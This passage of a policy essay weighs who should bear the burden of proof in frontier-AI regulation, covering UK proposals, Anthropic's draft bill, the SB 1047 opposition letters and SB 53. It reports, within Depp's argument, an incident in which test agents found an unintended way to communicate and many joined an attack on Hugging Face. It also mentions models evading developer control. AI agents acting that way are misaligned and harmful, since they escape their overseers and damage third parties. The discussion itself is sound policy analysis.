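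Leaving any of these gaps open would weaken the fixes for the others. If Parliament required safety evidence before release but set no threshold, developers would decide how much evidence was enough. If it set a threshold but required no independent checks, it would have to trust the developers' own figures. And if AISI found a model above the threshold but nobody could stop its release, the finding would have little effect. The committee wants government, accountable to Parliament, to decide which risks society should accept.

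One of the committee's proposals is a legal duty on AI developers to prevent harm. British workplace law requires employers to protect people as far as is reasonably practicable. If the Health and Safety Executive prosecutes an employer for failing to do so, the employer has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more. A similar rule for AI would put the burden of proof on developers without requiring them to prove that a model is safe. They could meet it with records of the precautions they considered and their reasons for rejecting some. But a prosecution normally follows a failure, so the rule would work best for harms that society can survive.

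*Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) records an exchange on November 30 in which Byrne questioned Burnham, the Prime Minister. Burnham set out four principles for AI: human control, transparency about risks and incidents, independent verification, and using AI for good. For independent verification, outside experts would check whether developers manage risks effectively, possibly from inside the companies. Burnham also quoted a letter in which AISI warned, with a great deal of uncertainty, that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them.

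A week later, his business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a British law that would require independent testing. According to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), Reynolds argued that most frontier development is in the United States and China, so a British law would do little to restrain it and could leave Britain without access to the models. The government prefers to seek international safeguards during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

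Britain risks losing access to these models because it is a much smaller market than the EU, and the loss would matter because it needs them for its own cyber defence. But a demanding safety threshold is more likely to drive companies away than a testing requirement. AISI already tests many of the same models, so a law making its access compulsory would require little extra from companies that now cooperate. The law would matter most when a company, or the White House, preferred not to cooperate. It would have less effect on downloadable models from developers with no business in Britain.

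### Anthropic's draft bill

Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026), drawing on a report by Politico, describes a draft bill that Anthropic has given American lawmakers. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically assess developers and their most advanced models. The evaluators would have to report any imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. The department could then ask a federal judge to order the developer to halt the model's release or stop using it.

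The government would need to show a "foreseeable, imminent risk" that the model would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Because the burden of proof would be on the government, the model would stay available if the evidence were inconclusive.

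The harm threshold closely matches the one in SB 53, and it also sets the size of the harm without giving a probability. The word "imminent" makes it hard to apply to a risk that builds up over years. Suppose evaluators think a model has a 1 in 100 chance of causing an attack that kills more than 50 people in the next five years. That is about 1 in 500 a year, ten times the frequency at which Britain's Health and Safety Executive considers such accidents at an industrial site intolerable. A judge could still reasonably decide that the attack was not imminent.

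The required evidence would be difficult to produce before a disaster. AISI's tests can show that a model is able to take over a well-defended network, but not that someone is about to use it to cause $1 billion in damage. A judge would have a clearer case if a model had already escaped its developer's control and begun attacking hospitals. The bill would therefore be more useful as an emergency power than as a way to check that models are safe before release.

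The draft would let companies pay their evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the findings. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but an evaluator could still worry about losing a client. Tech Times UK points out that the 72-hour reporting period starts only when an assessment ends, so a danger that evaluators noticed in the first week of a long assessment might go unreported for months. The draft would also prevent other federal agencies from suspending a model under the framework, and would override some state rules on disclosure, incident reports and outside evaluation.

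### Amodei's five principles

In November, Amodei proposed a broader outline for a federal law. Its five principles are risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI building better AI without people), and pacing frontier AI development as a whole.

Following the first three principles would produce evidence, and developers could do so in some form today. Anthropic already publishes risk reports and has outside evaluators working inside the company. As with the laws in force, who bears the burden of proof would depend on what happens when an assessment is inconclusive. A law can require a developer to assess a risk, but the developer has to prove the risk acceptable only if the law forbids release until it does.

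A regulator could apply speed limits and pacing without showing that any particular model is dangerous. Both would give researchers more time to develop tests and safeguards. The regulator would still have to measure how much AI is speeding up research, which METR and Anthropic already disagree about.

Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through a lack of reasonable care, even if they complied with every safety law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees, but adds that liability is not enough on its own. Someone who sues over a lack of care normally has to prove it after the harm has happened, and no company could pay for a large enough catastrophe. Mowshowitz also welcomes Amodei's view that a federal law should mainly set a minimum and let states go further in most areas. The exceptions would matter for SB 53 and the laws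 it inspired, since Anthropic's draft bill would reportedly override some state rules.

### Testing and approval before release

The AI Threat Prevention Act is closer to approval regulation. The Future of Life Institute published it in December 2026, noting that no federal law required anyone to evaluate a model's risks before release. The Act would require independent testing before a developer used or deployed a system, and it would ban the most dangerous systems. Because testing would be required before use, the Act would also cover models that a company runs only internally. The developer would bear at least part of the burden of proof, because it could not use or deploy an untested model.

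Independent testers can already examine a model's hacking skills or its ability to help with biological weapons, as AISI and others do. Whether these tests would show that the model is safe depends on the pass mark. A developer could comply with a law that only required testing even if the results were alarming. If the law also required evidence that the model would never cause a catastrophe, no developer could comply.

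Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, has called for AI to require approval, as drugs do. According to Business Quarter, Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's Secret Intelligence Service (MI6), wants independent researchers to have access to advanced models before their commercial release. In December 2026, she compared this to safety assessment in aviation and the pharmaceutical industry. She also contrasted AISI's annual funding of £80 million with worldwide AI spending of more than £2 trillion, over 25,000 times as much.

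Drug-style approval would put the burden of proof on developers, who could already produce suitable evidence for some products built on frontier models. For example, a hospital can test a product that sorts X-rays by comparing its results with those of doctors on thousands of patients. No comparable trial could measure the risk that a general-purpose model causes a catastrophe, because researchers could not safely let one happen.

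An approval law for frontier models would therefore need a requirement that developers can meet. Russell's ceiling of 1 in 100 million a year for loss of control would amount to a ban for now, since no developer has evidence for a figure that low. A less strict law could require a developer to show that a model fails a fixed set of weapons tasks by a clear margin, or that its safeguards withstand a month of attacks by government testers. A developer could meet either requirement today with a weak enough model or strong enough safeguards. The regulator could then refuse a model when the results were unclear, but its approval would cover only the dangers it had tested for.

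## Whether companies resist regulation because safety cannot be shown in advance

Letters about SB 1047, a California bill, suggest that some opponents resisted it because companies could not comply with it. In 2024, trade groups for AI companies told the state's lawmakers that developers cannot assure the safety of frontier models in advance. Other opponents gave reasons that would apply just as well if safety were easy to show.

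The explanation has four premises:

1. A proposed law demands proof of safety before release.
2. No developer can supply the proof.
3. The law would therefore stop releases.
4. Companies oppose the law for that reason.

The second premise holds if the law demands strict proof or sets Russell's ceiling, but not if it accepts weaker evidence. The third depends on whether a developer without proof must withhold its model or may release it with extra precautions. The first and fourth concern actual bills and companies, so readers can check them against the texts of bills and letters.

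### Whether a developer that cannot comply should wait

Even if all four premises were true, the law might still be a good one. In his 2023 statement to the Senate, Russell wanted developers to "demonstrate rigorously to regulators that their systems are safe" before release, as with nuclear power, aviation and medicines. Under that rule, a developer that can't show its model is safe can't release it, even if nobody else could show it either. Similarly, if nobody knew how to test an aircraft maker's new wing, the FAA would withhold the certificate until somebody found a way. Russell seems willing to accept this result for AI. He wrote that further development towards human-level general-purpose AI, with current levels of safety and understanding, "presents an unacceptable risk".

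A further, practical argument for putting the burden of proof on developers is that they control most of the evidence. If the government has to show that a model is dangerous, a developer that never looks for dangers gives it no evidence to use. Requiring the developer to show that the model is safe before it can reach the market forces the developer to look.

The comparison with aircraft is weaker in light of their history. In 1903, nobody could have supplied the evidence that certification requires today. The United States began certifying aircraft in 1927, more than 23 years after the first powered flight, when it could learn from a long record of crashes. But each early crash killed only a few people, so society could tolerate learning that way.

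### The case against proof before release

*Certified Uncertain*, Depp's September 2026 essay for the Committee for Justice, a conservative American legal group, argues that no finite set of tests can show how a model will behave with every user, tool and request. He describes the OpenAI incident of July 2026, in which about 1,200 agents in a cybersecurity test found an unintended way to communicate and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face. Outside investigators spent six days on site and still reached only preliminary conclusions. An examiner can hardly establish how a model will behave in every future use when experts struggle to establish what happened in a single past test.

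A demand for strict proof would also bar most general-purpose technologies. In joint comments on SB 1047 with the research group EleutherAI and Hugging Face, Mozilla pointed out that the developer of a word processor can't assure anyone that no criminal will use it to write a ransom note. Anthropic (2024) agreed in a July letter that courts should not blame a laptop maker for a terrorist's plans, because the maker can't prevent them. But it argued that AI is different because developers can in principle train a system to refuse to help, so they have a duty to investigate catastrophic uses and take reasonable measures against them. The ability to train such refusals is a good reason to require care, but it doesn't make strict proof possible.

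Depp next draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who held that much useful knowledge does not exist until people act in particular circumstances. On this view, a laboratory can't list every way a hospital or bank will combine a model with its own data and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) with the example of software that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software seemed accurate in its developer's tests but missed about two-thirds of cases in hospital use. The example also supports the case for independent testing before sale, because a trial in a few hospitals would probably have revealed the problem.

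Delay can also lead to deaths. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) criticises resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers, since each year of waiting means more people are hurt in crashes. For frontier models, whether waiting saves lives overall depends on how seriously one takes the risk of catastrophe. Suppose that 100,000 people die because a model whose medical discoveries would have saved them is released a year later. With eight billion people alive, the wait still saves more lives on average if it lowers the chance of human extinction by more than 1 in 80,000. Nobody can measure whether a year of testing would lower it that much. Someone who thinks the danger is imaginary will count only the deaths caused by waiting, while Russell would consider a reduction of 1 in 80,000 well worth having.

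Foreign rivals might keep developing AI while domestic companies wait. SIIA and CTA (2024), two American technology trade associations, warned that SB 1047 would push users to less safe foreign models. Amodei makes a related argument against a complete pause, that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. A national approval law could cover foreign models sold in the country, which partly answers the trade associations, but it couldn't stop a foreign government from developing a model for its own use.

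Depp also worries that certification may protect large companies from competition and lawsuits. Large companies can spread the cost of an audit over billions of dollars in revenue, but a start-up can't. In *Riegel v. Medtronic*, the US Supreme Court held that patients could not sue over the approved design and labelling of a medical device that had received the FDA's premarket approval. Lawmakers could avoid that result for AI by stating, as Amodei proposes, that compliance does not limit liability.

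Depp would replace the single examination with continuous checking, as in drug manufacturing. A manufacturer designs its process for quality, shows that the process works, and keeps verifying it during commercial production. But the manufacturer must also show the regulator that the drug is safe and effective before selling it, and Depp wants to leave out that requirement.

Other critics emphasise resilience, which means preparing society to withstand harm and recover from it. For example, hospitals might keep working backups in case of a cyberattack, and software companies might repair flaws faster. Kapoor and colleagues want resilience to "become central" because it is the most neglected defence and because they expect highly capable models to stay widely available. In their essay, they present it as one of a broad set of defences. *AI as Normal Technology* argues more directly against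 limiting who can have powerful AI, on the grounds that such limits are hard to enforce and leave society dependent on a single line of defence.

Resilience, such as a hospital's ability to restore its files from a backup, is useful under any law, since an approved model can still fail and a foreign one may never be examined. But it is a poor substitute for checks before release when the harm could be irreversible, as with a virus that has spread around the world.

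The critics are right that a regulator can't demand strict proof that a frontier model is safe, but Depp himself says that drug approval manages uncertainty without removing it. If a regulator accepted weaker evidence for AI too, the disagreement would be about whether the reduction in risk justifies the cost and delay.

### What SB 1047 demanded

State senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 is a good test of the first premise because its early versions came close to requiring proof. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) describes the March 2024 version, which covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and others with similar abilities. Before training, a developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination", meaning that it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close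 to having one. Hazardous capabilities included making it significantly easier to cause mass casualties with a biological weapon, or $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The developer had to certify its determination under penalty of perjury.

The determination was hard to make because it had to account for changes that outside experts might make to the model after training, so a developer couldn't rely on refusals that someone could train away. But a developer without a positive determination could still train and release its model if it adopted safeguards, kept the ability to shut the model down and found no "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. A developer that made a good-faith mistake could also avoid a violation by reporting it promptly and stopping use of the model until it complied.

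The first and third premises are therefore false even for this early version. A company that could not rule out hazardous capabilities would have faced more duties, but not an automatic ban.

Legislators later weakened the requirement. The amended text on LegiPlex, a website that tracks legislation, replaces "reasonably exclude the possibility" with "provide reasonable assurance". It also renames the determination a "limited duty exemption", which is clearer because qualifying developers would be exempt from some of the bill's duties. Under the bill, reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty", according to Mozilla's comments. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee then proposed removing the exemption and requiring outside audits from 2028. By late August, the bill would have required developers to take "reasonable care" that their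 models did not cause a catastrophe and to send the attorney general a statement of compliance, according to NDTV's *OpenAI says California's controversial AI bill will hurt innovation*.

A company can show reasonable care without ruling out a catastrophe. If opponents objected only to an impossible standard of proof, the change to reasonable care should have satisfied most of them.

### What the opponents wrote

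Some of the early letters do support the fourth premise. In March, a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber, 2024) objected that developers could not certify a model as safe from any possible hazard, "even if someone removes all the protections" they had added. This was a fair criticism of the determination, but it left out the other route to release. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* similarly described the exemption as if it required developers to guarantee that nobody could misuse their models.

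Meta raised a related objection in June. According to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*, Meta criticized the bill for "creating a mandate to meet standards that don't exist" and said there were no benchmarks for the safety tests it required. The newsletter *Big Tech and the little guy* (2024) reports that Meta also feared developers would be liable for scenarios they "aren't equipped to prevent", and said this would discourage them from sharing models openly.

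SIIA and CTA stated the second premise most clearly at the end of August, after the amendments. They wrote that the bill assumed developers could assure the safety of their models, and therefore that standards existed to measure the risks of misuse and error. They called this "simply not the case". House Science Committee Democrats (2024), who also opposed the bill, likewise described AI safety as an unsolved technical problem.

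Other opponents hardly changed their arguments when the bill changed. In a coalition letter in May, SIIA (2024) had dismissed the softer wording as making no real difference. In an August letter, the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA, 2024) still attacked the phrase "reasonably exclude". Another trade group, CCIA (2024), accepted that the August amendments dealt with some concerns, such as the penalty for perjury, but said the bill still created "untenable liability risks".

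The trade group NetChoice (2024) opposed the bill because the harms it addressed were "entirely theoretical". This argument fits poorly with the claim that developers can't assure safety. If a model couldn't help anyone cause mass casualties, its developer should find it easier to give reasonable assurance of that. Opponents used both arguments to request a veto, so at least some of the opposition didn't depend on whether safety can be shown.

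### Two companies, two answers

In its July letter, Anthropic declined to support the bill unless legislators changed it. The company objected mainly to "pre-harm enforcement", which would let the state sue a developer for inadequate precautions before any harm had occurred. It said this might suit a mature industry, but that nobody yet knew which AI safety precautions worked best. Anthropic's leaders had spent months drafting their own safety policy and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product.

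Anthropic proposed a three-part alternative. Developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train would publish a safety plan, but the state would not prescribe its contents. Before any harm occurred, the state would act mainly against companies that had no plan, failed to follow their plan or lied about it, and against imminent catastrophic risks. If a catastrophe happened and a poor plan had contributed to it, the developer would share liability. Anthropic wrote that the bill should focus on "holding companies responsible for causing actual catastrophes".

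Anthropic's position is close to the explanation that companies resist regulation because safety can't be shown in advance, since Anthropic doubted that anyone could yet say which precautions were enough. But it wanted to keep the duty to have a safety plan, and to change when the state could enforce the plan's quality. Like liability in general, its proposal can't compensate for a large enough catastrophe.

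Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" after the August amendments adopted many of the company's suggestions. It thought companies like itself could manage the burden of compliance.

On the same day, OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter. It argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models because they affect national security, and that state rules would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. In his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024), Senator Wiener said the letter "doesn't criticize a single" provision of the bill. This is slightly unfair, because OpenAI did object to giving state agencies responsibility for weapons risks. But it didn't argue that developers can't show their models are safe, or that reasonable care is too hard to show.

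The two companies built similar models and had the same difficulty showing that those models were safe. That difficulty can't explain why one company thought the bill was probably worth having and the other asked legislators to reject it.

Newsom (2024) vetoed SB 1047 on September 29. He said that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he did not say that the bill asked for impossible evidence.

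### Anthropic's rewritten safety pledge

Voluntary promises provide a different kind of evidence because companies set the terms themselves. In September 2023, Anthropic published its first scaling policy, a safety framework under which it would pause training if its models advanced faster than it could put the required safeguards in place. Anthropic replaced the policy in February 2026, and Time magazine reported that the company had dropped a pledge never to train a model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate.

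The word "guarantee" overstates the old policy, which required certain safeguards but not proof that they would work. But Time magazine was right that the commitment had become weaker. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and puts some of the most demanding safeguards in the second category.

Anthropic said that tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, that one company could hardly meet the strictest security requirements alone, and that governments had been slow to act. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were moving quickly.

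The trouble with tests supports the second premise, and it affected a company that had chosen its own standard. But a company doesn't have to continue after an unclear test result. It could wait for better evidence, and Anthropic's explanation suggests that competition made waiting unattractive.

### The training delay of November 2026

Nine months later, Anthropic did decide to wait, moving pre-training (the first main stage of training) of its next model from November to January, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026). The delay of at least six weeks was partly meant to improve security. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that over 100 employees moved to safety work. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" and said no incident had prompted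 the delay.

Anthropic's delay was short compared with the work that remains. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in December 2026 that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The delay did not bind other companies, and Anthropic could end it at any time. Still, it shows that a leading developer will sometimes accept a commercial cost when no law requires it to.

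The delay came with a call for such laws. In its 2024 letters, Anthropic wanted the state to rely mostly on liability after a catastrophe. Amodei now wants regulation as well as liability, although Anthropic's draft bill would leave the burden of proof on the government. The change may be consistent with the company's earlier position, because it predicted in its August 2024 letter that detailed rules might make sense in as little as two to three years.

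Amodei also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. Mowshowitz replies that Amodei has to believe careful work can make the risks acceptable, because only that belief justifies Anthropic's strategy. Someone who has to hold a belief may be slow to recognise evidence against it.

OpenAI's history also fits poorly with the idea that companies reject rules simply because they can't prove safety. In May 2023, its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate committee that it was "vital" for companies to follow safety requirements, including outside testing before release. He also proposed an agency to license the most capable models. Fifteen months later, OpenAI opposed a weaker state bill, although it could not prove its models safe at either time.

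### Other reasons to oppose a law

When a company writes to lawmakers, it uses the argument it expects to persuade them, which may not be its main reason for opposing a bill. It could have several other motives.

A company could oppose approval regulation because of the delay, even if it believed it could produce all the required evidence. If Amodei considers six weeks very substantial, a year-long review would be extremely damaging, even for a model that was certain to pass.

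The cost of paperwork is a weaker explanation for resistance from the largest developers. Anthropic said in July 2024 that applying its own safety policy was a reasonable burden for any company able to spend $100 million on training a model. The March version of SB 1047 also capped the penalty for a first violation at 10% of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, which would be $10 million for a model that cost $100 million.

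Liability probably mattered more, because a company's losses in court after a disaster could far exceed any such penalty. Depp argues that strict liability, which applies even to a careful company, would make developers pay for risks they didn't create or control. He cites a 2026 study by Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, which found that medical device makers introduced fewer new products in years when they faced product-liability lawsuits, but that the lawsuits also prompted them to develop safer devices.

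The original explanation is strongest for models that anyone can download, because their developers lose control of the copies. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warned that SB 1047's requirements were "perhaps impossible to comply with" for such models. In 2023, Russell proposed that every copy register itself and contain code that lets a regulator shut it down, which would end open release as it now works. Mozilla and EleutherAI don't compete with OpenAI or Anthropic to build the most capable models, so fear of losing that competition can't explain their objections.

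Competition can lead a company to support a law as well as oppose one. A developer that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals, but it keeps roughly the same position if a law slows them all. This could explain why Anthropic weakened its own pledge in February 2026 and asked for binding rules in November. Such a law might also keep out smaller competitors, as Depp fears. Sincere concern about safety would lead to similar requests, and the public record doesn't show how much each motive contributed.

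### Whether companies also oppose disclosure rules

If companies resist regulation because they can't show in advance that their systems are safe, they should have little objection to laws that only require them to publish their plans and test results, because a company can report honestly even when the results are worrying or inconclusive. Only some of the main objections to SB 1047 would also apply to a disclosure law.

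| Opponent | Main objection to SB 1047 | Would it apply to a disclosure law? |
|---|---|---|
| SIIA and CTA | Developers cannot assure safety | No |
| Meta | Tests and standards don't exist, and open release would suffer | Mostly no |
| Anthropic, in July 2024 | The state would enforce untested rules before any harm | No |
| CCIA | Developers would face too much liability | Only partly |
| OpenAI | The federal government should make the rules | Yes |
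| NetChoice | The harms are theoretical | Yes |

There was some evidence in 2024 that companies opposed regulation selectively. Meta, Microsoft and Google said little about SB 1047's protections for whistleblowers in their lengthy letters to lawmakers about the bill, according to Local News Matters' *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI regulation* (2024). Those protections didn't require anyone to show that a model was safe. But the companies may have said little because opposing whistleblowers in public would have looked bad, rather than because they supported the protections.

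SB 53, passed in 2025, was a better test because it replaced most of SB 1047's demands with disclosure. For example, SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down their models. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the amended SB 53 only required them to disclose information about that ability. That version also required annual outside audits of whether companies followed their own safety plans, but the final law did not.

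Anthropic endorsed SB 53, praising its disclosure requirements and contrasting them with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the earlier bill. The endorsement fit its 2024 letters. OpenAI's position was less clear. In August 2025, it asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with state rules if they had signed the EU's code of practice or a federal testing agreement. That would have limited California's role, in line with OpenAI's earlier preference for federal rules, but the request wasn't a refusal to disclose information.

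In 2024, CTA objected to Newsom that developers could not assure safety, yet TechCrunch reported in September 2025 that it was also lobbying against SB 53, which requires no such assurance. The earlier objection may have been sincere, but it can't explain CTA's opposition to SB 53.

Disclosure laws are also cheaper and less risky for companies than SB 1047 would have been, so accepting one doesn't prove that a company's earlier objection was about evidence. A law that required independent testing before release but set no pass mark would give a clearer indication of companies' motives. A company that opposed it could reasonably complain about delay, cost or secrecy, but not that the law demanded impossible proof.
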